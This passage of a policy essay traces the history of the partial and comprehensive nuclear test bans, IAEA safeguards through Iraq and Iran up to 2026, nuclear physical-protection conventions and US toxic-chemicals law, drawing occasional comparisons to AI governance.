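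The American and British governments wanted to keep the health effects of fallout separate from the question of a test ban. They backed a United Nations committee limited to technical matters, and each asked its own leading scientists for a report. Higuchi argues that this backfired. The two national reports, published in June 1956, disagreed about the cancer risk from strontium-90, and supporters of arms control used the disagreement to demand a halt to testing as a precaution. Between 1958 and 1960, residents and sympathetic scientists in places such as Minnesota and Wales began measuring radioactivity in local food themselves. They found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances of safety had little scientific basis.

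Fallout gave disarmament campaigners a harm to point to that was already happening, in peacetime, even to people with no opinion about missiles. The leading American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known children's doctor, looked anxiously at a little girl. But when SANE filled Madison Square Garden in May 1960, the speakers called for an end to the whole arms race. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing that had begun the year before. The campaign combined concern about present harms with concern about catastrophic risks, as Tokson and colleagues recommend for AI, and this worked very well until governments found a way to keep fallout out of milk without ending the tests.

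### Why the treaty stopped at the ground

The three nuclear powers had set out to negotiate a complete ban. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police one. A test in the open air spreads debris that aircraft can collect, but a small underground explosion mostly shakes the ground like a small earthquake. The scientists nevertheless concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That autumn the three governments stopped testing and began negotiations.

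In January 1959, American officials announced that new data made underground tests look much harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Soviet negotiators suspected a trick. The data were misleading, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

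The dispute then came down to how many suspicious events inspectors could investigate on site each year. The Americans wanted 20 visits, then 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. He regarded inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Although the numbers were close, the two sides had not agreed on how the inspections would work either. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a full ban in any case because they wanted to keep testing, and their opposition would probably have defeated it in the Senate.

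In January 1959, John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground until somebody solved the inspection problem. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that permitting any tests would leave a loophole for countries that wanted their first bomb. President Eisenhower still offered the Soviets a version of McCone's idea that April, with further talks to extend the ban later. Khrushchev rejected it and held out for a full ban.

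Meanwhile, weapons scientists were making a partial ban more practical. Higuchi describes how American opponents of arms control developed underground testing during the halt to contain fallout without giving up tests. Soviet scientists later did the same. Weapons laboratories now had a workable substitute, as deodorant makers did in the ozone case. Deodorant makers who gave up CFCs stopped adding to the damage to the ozone layer, but laboratories that moved their tests underground still developed new bombs.

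The halt ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for an agreement. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and isolate China, which was close to its first bomb. By the summer of 1963 Khrushchev had accepted that the two sides could not agree on a full ban, and negotiators in Moscow settled the partial one by the end of July.

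A complete ban was probably not achievable in 1963. The realistic alternatives were this treaty or continued open-air testing, with continued pressure for a full ban. The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty only on certain conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 that September. The campaign to end testing had therefore helped to produce a government commitment to further tests.

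### More tests and less protest

Standard tallies of known tests show how little the treaty restrained the United States.

| Period | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1958 | 151 | 75 |
| 1959–1963 | 153 | 138 |
| 1964–1968 | 229 | 75 |

The middle row includes almost three years in which neither country tested, so it makes a poor baseline. But the United States also tested far more after the treaty than in 1954–1958, before the halt had any real effect. Soviet testing fell at first, then rose to 116 tests in 1974–1978. The two countries had carried out about 520 tests by the end of 1962, and they carried out almost 1,200 more after the end of 1963.

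Some of the later American bombs were fifty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Both sides also developed more destructive missiles in these years, including ones that carried several warheads aimed at different targets. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster".

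The historian Paul Boyer (1984) documents the decline in public concern in *From Activism to Apathy*. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and soon the subject dropped off the list entirely. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew just 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

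The polls alone can't show that the treaty was responsible, because they are six years apart and much else changed in between. Boyer gives several other reasons for the decline. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved after the Cuban crisis, so people had some reason to think nuclear war was less likely, even though the arsenals were growing. Nuclear power stations gave nuclear technology a friendlier image. Strategists also explained, in technical language that few outsiders could follow or dispute, that the weapons existed only to deter an attack.

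Internal quarrels had also weakened the movement. In 1960, after a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, its leaders barred communists from membership. Several directors resigned and the student branch broke away. Young activists came to see SANE as stuffy and found the civil rights movement, with its sit-ins and marches, a more exciting model.

Attention then shifted to Vietnam. In 1969, when pollsters asked Americans to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned the Vietnam War and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. The agenda for a SANE board meeting in July 1966 was all Vietnam and related matters except for the ninth item, which covered both nuclear tests and disarmament.

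Vietnam probably explains why concern stayed low for so long, but it explains the initial fall less well because of the timing. The major American escalation began in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union dissolved. Some activists had moved on earlier, including a student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped nuclear disarmament in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. But this was also just after the treaty, and the war was not yet a big enough national issue to have forced them to switch.

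There is also direct evidence that the treaty reassured people. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed that Americans had stopped searching for a solution to the nuclear danger. He attributed this to the treaty, the easing of the Cuban conflict, and signs of better relations with Moscow. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the main radical student group of the decade, cited the treaty in its 1963 manifesto as a sign that the government wanted to avoid nuclear war, and decided to concentrate on other issues. This is much better evidence of crowding out than anyone has produced for the spray-can ban, but the treaty was itself part of the improvement in relations, so no one can neatly separate their effects.

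Higuchi adds that moving the tests underground hid the arms race's harm to health and the environment from the public. A family in Minnesota could find strontium in its milk, but it had no way to notice a bomb exploding far below the Nevada desert. The campaign had relied on evidence produced by the tests, and after the treaty there was much less of it. In Higuchi's account, even people already harmed by atmospheric tests got little attention, because the argument had been about contamination of the whole planet.

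Mass protest did return in the early 1980s. By then, governments had spent almost two decades building weapons with very little public opposition.

### From a partial ban to a full one

The treaty did succeed at its narrower purpose. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but both faced growing international pressure to stop. Higuchi points out that no newly declared nuclear power has tested in the open air since. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested underground from the start. Even countries outside the treaty now follow the rule that three governments accepted in 1963, and it has almost certainly saved many lives.

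The treaty's preamble also committed its members to seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and to continue negotiating toward that goal. For years those negotiations produced little. The next agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This strengthened the restrictions only slightly, since most of the tests the two countries wanted to do were below the limit.

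Even this treaty did not come into force until 1990. *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk, recounts that it sat in the Senate during the Reagan years while officials argued about whether the Soviets were cheating. Part of the difficulty was measuring the size of an explosion from thousands of miles away. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists take measurements at one of its own tests, which Khrushchev would not have accepted.

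Other countries tried to use the 1963 treaty to get a full ban. A third of its members could demand a conference to amend it, and enough did to force one in January 1991. But an amendment needed majority approval and the consent of all three original members, which had the most testing to give up. Two of the three, the United States and Britain, opposed a full ban, so the attempt failed. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for adjustments avoids such vetoes.

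The end of the Cold War made possible a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the amendment conference had failed to produce. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in 1994. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, reports that the Geneva conference could act only by consensus and failed to reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Bill Clinton signed it with the pen that Kennedy had used for the partial ban.

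The use of the same pen to sign both treaties is weak evidence that the partial ban led to the full one. Negotiators were able to write a new treaty, with a new organisation and a worldwide monitoring network, mainly because the Soviet-American rivalry had ended. The partial ban's contribution was less tangible. It gave campaigners a public promise they could quote for thirty years, and it helped create a habit of treating some tests as unacceptable. The long argument over underground tests had also given governments a reason to pay for better seismology, which later made a full ban easier to check.

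This counts as widening, since the new treaty was meant to restrain the development of weapons as well as reduce fallout. But it took 33 years. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had already used their tests to develop the weapons that campaigners in 1963 had hoped to prevent. They had much less to lose by stopping then, which is part of the reason they agreed to it.

### The test ban in late 2026

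The comprehensive treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It can take effect only if ratified by all 44 listed countries that had nuclear technology in the 1990s, so any one of them can block it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* puts the total in September 2026 at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Tonga's ratification was one of the latest, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, a notice from the treaty's organisation, CTBTO. But the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

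Countries have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. That restraint has come under more strain since October 2025, when President Trump announced an order to start testing American weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China deny Trump's accusation that they have been testing secretly.

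The most specific American charge is that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its old test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, calls the available seismic data inconclusive. The monitoring network works better than its designers expected, but it may miss a tiny explosion or fail to distinguish it from an earthquake or a conventional blast. Negotiators in 1959 were divided over the same problem, but with much larger explosions.

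On-site inspections might settle such a dispute, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, so for now the inspectors can only practise. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the head of the treaty organisation, Robert Floyd, describes a November exercise in Namibia in which about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, searched for signs of an imaginary test. Governments are also trying to manage without the treaty's inspectors. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect small nuclear tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country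 visit the other's nuclear sites.

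## Nuclear materials: from declared stocks to hidden programmes

A separate regime from the test bans covers the material inside nuclear weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make, so governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons try to track these materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people propose as a model for overseeing AI, does this through safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that countries do not use nuclear material for weapons.

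Safeguards began around 1960 with individual reactors. In the early 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons began to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. But for the next twenty years, inspectors looked almost entirely at the material and sites governments had declared. This changed after 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb.

### Counting nuclear material

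Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel.

The IAEA's basic unit for safeguards is the significant quantity, the amount of material that could be enough to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) gives the main figures.

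| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which inspectors should detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The deadlines reflect how long a country would need to make each material usable in a weapon. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, the deadline is three months. In *Safeguarding the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Principles of IAEA Safeguards*, Gruemm (1983), who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, dates the first numerical goals to 1977.

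An inspection is much like a stocktake. The government supplies the design of each plant and regular accounts of the material in it. Inspectors compare these with the plant's own records, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for:

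opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Measurement errors matter more in large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that for the largest reprocessing plants, accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

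### From single reactors to whole countries

The first proposals went much further than safeguards. In the 1940s, some governments wanted an international organisation to own all the world's dangerous nuclear material. Jennekens (1988), a later head of safeguards, writes that this idea was not viable. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had warned in November 1945 that no system of safeguards could guarantee that "a nation bent on aggression" would not make atomic weapons. So governments understood the larger danger more than a decade before the IAEA's first inspection.

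Nuclear safeguards started small. Countries that exported reactors and fuel made their customers promise to use them peacefully, and some sent inspectors to check. The IAEA, founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy as well as control it, gradually took over these inspections. Its safeguards division had five professional staff in 1959, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1987). That year it drew up its first procedures, for a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. The agency's first general rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. By 1968 it had extended them to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories, in INFCIRC/66.

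An agreement based on INFCIRC/66 covers particular reactors, equipment or shipments, along with any nuclear material produced from them. A country could legally run another reactor next door with no inspections. Countries could also dispute what a promise of peaceful use covered. In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied before IAEA safeguards existed. The agency then rewrote its standard agreement to rule out nuclear explosives of any kind.

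By then, many countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. All its members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee of nearly 50 governments met 82 times to turn the safeguards promise into a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971.

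The agreements on single facilities clearly helped. Some governments had doubted that international inspections could work, but Carlson and colleagues describe confidence growing as the agency carried them out during the 1960s. George Bunn, an American negotiator of the NPT, recalled that the United States was at one stage prepared to accept a treaty without any verification. Instead, the negotiators could assign verification to an existing inspectorate, and the new model agreement borrowed many of its concepts from INFCIRC/66. Moving from particular reactors to whole countries was a very large step, but in the terms used for the other cases it was mostly strengthening, because the harm was still that a country might use peaceful technology to build a bomb.

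### Why inspectors stayed at declared sites

INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that this always included material a government had failed to declare. She has good evidence from the negotiations, where the other negotiators rejected one country's proposal that inspections should be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned".

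In practice, inspectors did little more than check declared material at agreed points in declared plants. They looked for discrepancies that would reveal whether a government had moved material from a declared plant to a secret one. But a secret programme with its own supply of uranium might never involve a declared plant, so these checks could miss it.

In 1983 Gruemm called the alternative, "a kind of international police organization with inspectors roaming around in sovereign States", universally unacceptable. Carlson and colleagues, who quote this remark, add that the agency knew of no method for detecting a completely separate programme. Its officials expected governments with intelligence services to pass on any suspicions.

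The agency's habits reinforced these limits. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, by Bytchkov and Carlson, describes how the agency kept the "facility-level concept" it had developed in the 1960s. A reactor of a given type got nearly the same inspections whether the agreement covered only that reactor or the whole country. Inspectors aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity from each facility, and the agency judged its performance by how often it met that goal. Around 1990 it set out these routines in the detailed Safeguards Criteria, just before events in Iraq showed what those routines missed.

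Some inspectors came to think the law required them to check only what a state declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked for the IAEA said publicly that inspectors could examine only what Iraq declared. The US government commissioned a history of the INFCIRC/153 negotiations to find out what the drafters had intended. The history was ready in 1984, but officials kept it classified until 1996.

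This was lock-in, mainly of routine and politics. The agreements of the 1970s already covered undeclared material, but inspectors still worked much as they had in the 1960s. The agreements' section on procedures made this easier. It confines routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and describes their aim as detecting the diversion of material. It allows special inspections, which can reach undeclared places, only after consultation with the government. An inspector who worked from these procedures every day could easily conclude that finding undeclared material was not part of the job.

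### Iraq and the reforms that followed

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. In November 1981, two inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and reported no problem. Gruemm later defended the agency, writing that inspectors should not speculate about a government's intentions.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA access to all of Iraq. Inspectors found undeclared nuclear material, several attempts to enrich uranium, experiments in extracting plutonium and work on a weapon design. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors had been visiting.

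The discovery was a triggering event, but it mainly changed what governments would tolerate. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's Board of Governors took three steps that did not need a new treaty. It confirmed that inspectors had to check whether declarations were complete as well as accurate, asked for such a check in South Africa, which had just accepted comprehensive safeguards, and reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections.

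North Korea soon showed that a legal right to inspect might not secure access. Inspectors found evidence that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two apparent waste stores. The government refused, and refused again when the IAEA formally requested a special inspection in February 1993. The IAEA's Board declared North Korea in violation of its agreement, but inspectors still could not get in.

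Later that year the agency began Programme 93+2, so named because it was supposed to finish within two years. Its staff sorted the proposed reforms into those the IAEA could make under existing agreements and those that needed new consent.

| Period | Step | What it added | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | Board decisions | Checks for undeclared material; renewed backing for special inspections; earlier notice of new plants | Existing agreements |
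| From 1995 | Programme 93+2, Part I | Analysis of all available information about a country; unannounced inspections and environmental samples at declared sites | Existing agreements |
| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol, from Part II | Wider declarations; access beyond declared sites | New consent from each country |
| From 2004 | State-level concept | Inspection plans based on a country's possible routes to a bomb | Existing agreements, though some governments disputed this |

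Environmental sampling probably changed what inspectors could find at declared sites more than any other method. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles can reveal work the operator left out of its accounts.

The Additional Protocol requires governments to report on activities such as nuclear research, uranium mining and the manufacture of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit the sites of these activities, usually with 24 hours' notice. Special inspections had already allowed access to undeclared sites in principle, but asking for one amounts to an accusation. Visits under the Protocol are routine, so the agency can look into a small oddity without starting a diplomatic crisis.

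In return, governments can get fewer inspections at less sensitive plants if the IAEA reaches the "broader conclusion" that all of their country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor whose inspections might fall from four a year to one.

The older system contributed a great deal to these reforms. By 1991 the agency had trained inspectors, laboratories, computer systems and twenty years of accounts to check new information against. Carlson and colleagues think the agency was fortunate to have had that time to prepare. But the older system's routines had also led governments to trust a conclusion that covered only part of the danger. Perhaps the agency could have begun analysing satellite images and trade records in the 1980s, but it is hard to believe that governments would have accepted anything like the Additional Protocol before Iraq's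 hidden programme was discovered.

### Resistance and slow adoption

The state-level concept was meant to complete the move away from treating each plant separately. Under it, analysts consider how a particular country might get material for a weapon, for example by secretly enriching uranium, and then plan inspections to detect those activities. The IAEA first used the term in a report on its work in 2004, and for years hardly anyone objected to the concept.

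In 2012 Russia began to challenge the concept, and several other countries shared some of its concerns. They feared that the agency would make political judgements about countries it distrusted, and complained that its staff had introduced the concept without the Board's formal approval. Rockwood found Russia's opposition surprising because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear power, has no comprehensive agreement.

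Some governments went further, arguing that the agency could look for undeclared material only in countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. That would have reversed the decisions of 1991 to 1993. Others accepted that inspectors could follow up signs of secret work but denied that they could go looking for such signs. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA in the 1990s, had already compared such an approach to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

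The critics had a reasonable point about fairness. Under the old Safeguards Criteria, two reactors of the same type got the same inspections whichever country they were in, and everyone could see the standard. Carlson and colleagues support the state-level concept but regret the loss of this transparency. In 2014 the agency's member states agreed that the work could continue, provided it stayed within existing agreements and the agency consulted the countries concerned.

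Countries have adopted the Additional Protocol gradually. According to the IAEA, 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force by mid-2025, and 144 of them also had the Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought it into force in 2026. The European Union said in a statement that year that the agency had reached its broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others. Most countries with nuclear facilities have accepted the Protocol, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria had still not done so almost 25 years after the Board approved it.

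Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. But a country that plans to cheat can decline the Protocol or stop applying it, and nobody can force it to continue.

### Iran in 2026

Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006, and again for several years until February 2021, but never ratified it. It also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the programme's activities used undeclared nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

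That same day, Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November, in which the agency admits it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

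Inspectors did return for a while. In September 2025 Iran agreed to new procedures, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it then had access to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran. Iran ended the agreement in November, after the Board passed another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

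The most worrying gap is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's June report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by late November 2026 they had not seen it for over 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling.

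Iranian officials reply that normal inspections are impossible while the American president threatens further attacks. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), they also worry about the confidentiality of what they tell the agency, and have complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on their nuclear programme. The attacks have given Iran a real reason to worry about disclosing where its material is, but they cannot be why it stopped applying the Protocol more than four years earlier.

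The reforms of the 1990s still give the agency some information. For example, commercial satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but such images cannot be used to measure the uranium itself. The Russian magazine *Profil* (2026) reported in late November that Iranian lawmakers had registered bills to leave the NPT. Leaving would remove the legal basis for comprehensive safeguards in Iran.

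### Theft: from shipments to storerooms

Safeguards can reveal that nuclear material is missing, but IAEA inspectors don't guard the stocks. Each government is responsible for preventing theft, and international rules on this developed separately from safeguards.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, concentrated on international transport. Members had to guard shipments to agreed standards and could not allow exports without assurances that others would do the same. They also had to make nuclear theft a crime and either prosecute or extradite suspects. But the convention set no standards for guarding material in domestic use or storage, where most of it remains nearly all the time.

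The preamble stresses the importance of protecting material within each country, so the drafters knew about this gap. But many governments regarded guards and fences inside their borders as their own business. International shipments were easier to regulate because they already involved at least two countries.

The danger of theft from domestic sites became obvious after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, in small amounts that could pass for normal production losses. Police found it only by chance. Two years later, Czech police seized 2.7 kg in Prague, though neither amount was enough for a bomb.

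Experts were already discussing changes to the convention when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made nuclear terrorism a much more urgent concern. In July 2005 the members adopted an amendment that requires them to protect civilian nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport. The amendment also widened the convention to cover sabotage of nuclear facilities, which could spread radiation over a wide area even if nothing is stolen.

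The amendment could take effect only after two-thirds of the convention's members had ratified it. This took until May 2016, despite encouragement from the nuclear security summits that President Obama started in 2010. The United States ratified it only in 2015.

Negotiators of the amendment could build on the original convention's definitions, criminal offences and existing membership, but neither the convention nor the amendment provided for inspectors. Governments must follow general principles, such as planning for realistic threats, but they decide for themselves how much security is enough and whether to invite foreign experts to review their arrangements.

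### Military stocks

Both regimes leave out military material, and the amended convention does so explicitly. Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for IAEA inspection and can withdraw them at any time. When the agency is short of money, it usually cuts these inspections first. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so safeguards there apply only to particular facilities and materials.

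In one respect, the agreements of the 1970s cover less than the earlier ones. The earlier agreements, on single facilities, ruled out any military purpose, while the NPT prohibits only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. A country without nuclear weapons can therefore remove uranium from normal safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement with the IAEA. No country had used this exemption by 2020, but Brazil and Australia plan to have nuclear-powered submarines.

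Public estimates put the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium at roughly 1,800 tonnes. Between three-quarters and four-fifths of this is in military stocks or came from them, depending on how one counts material governments have declared surplus. The figures are rough because most nuclear powers publish little about their stocks. The military share alone is tens of thousands of significant quantities.

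The IAEA has tried to extend its work to some of this material. From 1996 to 2002, it worked with the United States and Russia on ways to verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' designs. The two governments never put the system into use.

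## Industrial chemicals: a law that stalled and a treaty list that grew

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on two materials, plutonium and uranium, while chemical regulators deal with tens of thousands of substances, and companies introduce more every year. Many are probably harmless, but some cause cancer or damage developing brains, and some last so long in the environment that nobody can get them back once a factory releases them.

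In 1976 the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the EPA authority over almost every industrial chemical, but the agency restricted very few of them over the next forty years. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that governments adopted in 2001, began with a much narrower scope of 12 pollutants and now covers 37.

### The burden of proof

The American law was broad from the start. It allowed the EPA to act against any industrial chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, wherever people came across it. (Pesticides, drugs, food and cosmetics have their own laws.) Its main weakness was its treatment of chemicals already on the market. Companies had to submit new chemicals for review but could keep selling existing ones without any safety tests, as Rothschild (2023) explains in *Unreasonable Risk*, a history of the Act's best-known failure.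 The EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 of these older chemicals, which still make up the vast majority of chemicals in use.

To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after taking economic costs into account, and then choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. If a company sued, judges would uphold the rule only if "substantial evidence" supported it, a stricter test than most federal regulations face. Evidence was also hard to get, because the EPA could make a company test a chemical only after finding that it might be dangerous or that companies produced it in large amounts, and it had to issue a formal rule each time.

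The EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals by 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. It had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. One was polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids used in electrical equipment, which the Act itself required the EPA to ban. Another was CFCs, restricted by the 1978 spray-can ban.

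### The asbestos test case

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because scientists widely agreed by the 1960s that its fibres cause cancer. The EPA chose it to test what the Act could do. The agency announced its plans in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies and issued a ban on most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450–800 million.

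Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos is toxic but found several faults in the agency's case. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without working out how many lives a milder rule would save. For some products, it had estimated exposure by analogy with other products, and it had announced this method only after the public hearings closed.

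The agency had also counted only the lives saved over the next 13 years and treated later ones as an unquantified benefit. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so this left out much of the reason for a ban. By the EPA's figures, the whole rule would have cost roughly $2–5 million per life saved, which is not outlandish. But the judges looked at each product separately, and for asbestos pipe the cost was tens of millions of dollars per life saved.

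The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists the few bans that survived, which cover flooring felt, rollboard, certain kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos. The agency never reissued the rest of the rule, and did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section until Congress amended the Act in 2016.

Many officials and campaigners concluded that if the EPA could not use the Act to ban asbestos, it could not use it to ban anything, and they blamed the Act's requirement to weigh costs against benefits. Rothschild's archival research points instead to the White House budget office, which had spent years disputing whether the EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos, and to the EPA's refusal to put numbers on many of the benefits. Rothschild argues that the EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had.

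That criticism of the EPA's case is convincing, but the legal burden still looks unreasonable. The agency had spent ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record on one of the best-understood carcinogens. Even if a better analysis would have won, the EPA could not have repeated that effort for hundreds of less familiar chemicals.

### State laws and the bargain of 2016

For 25 years after the ruling, members of Congress who wanted a stronger law could not get enough Republican support. State legislatures changed the politics by passing their own laws. By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms, including bans on some flame retardants and on phthalates, which soften plastic. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so they often followed the strictest rule everywhere. Maine, for example, banned bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics,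 from some children's products, and the toymaker Hasbro then removed it from its whole range.

The chemical industry then pressed Republicans for uniform federal rules. Democrats wanted to stop the EPA from considering costs when it decided whether a risk was unreasonable, and in return they accepted broader limits on state laws. Congress passed the resulting Lautenberg Act in 2016 with support from both parties.

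| Subject | Under the 1976 Act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
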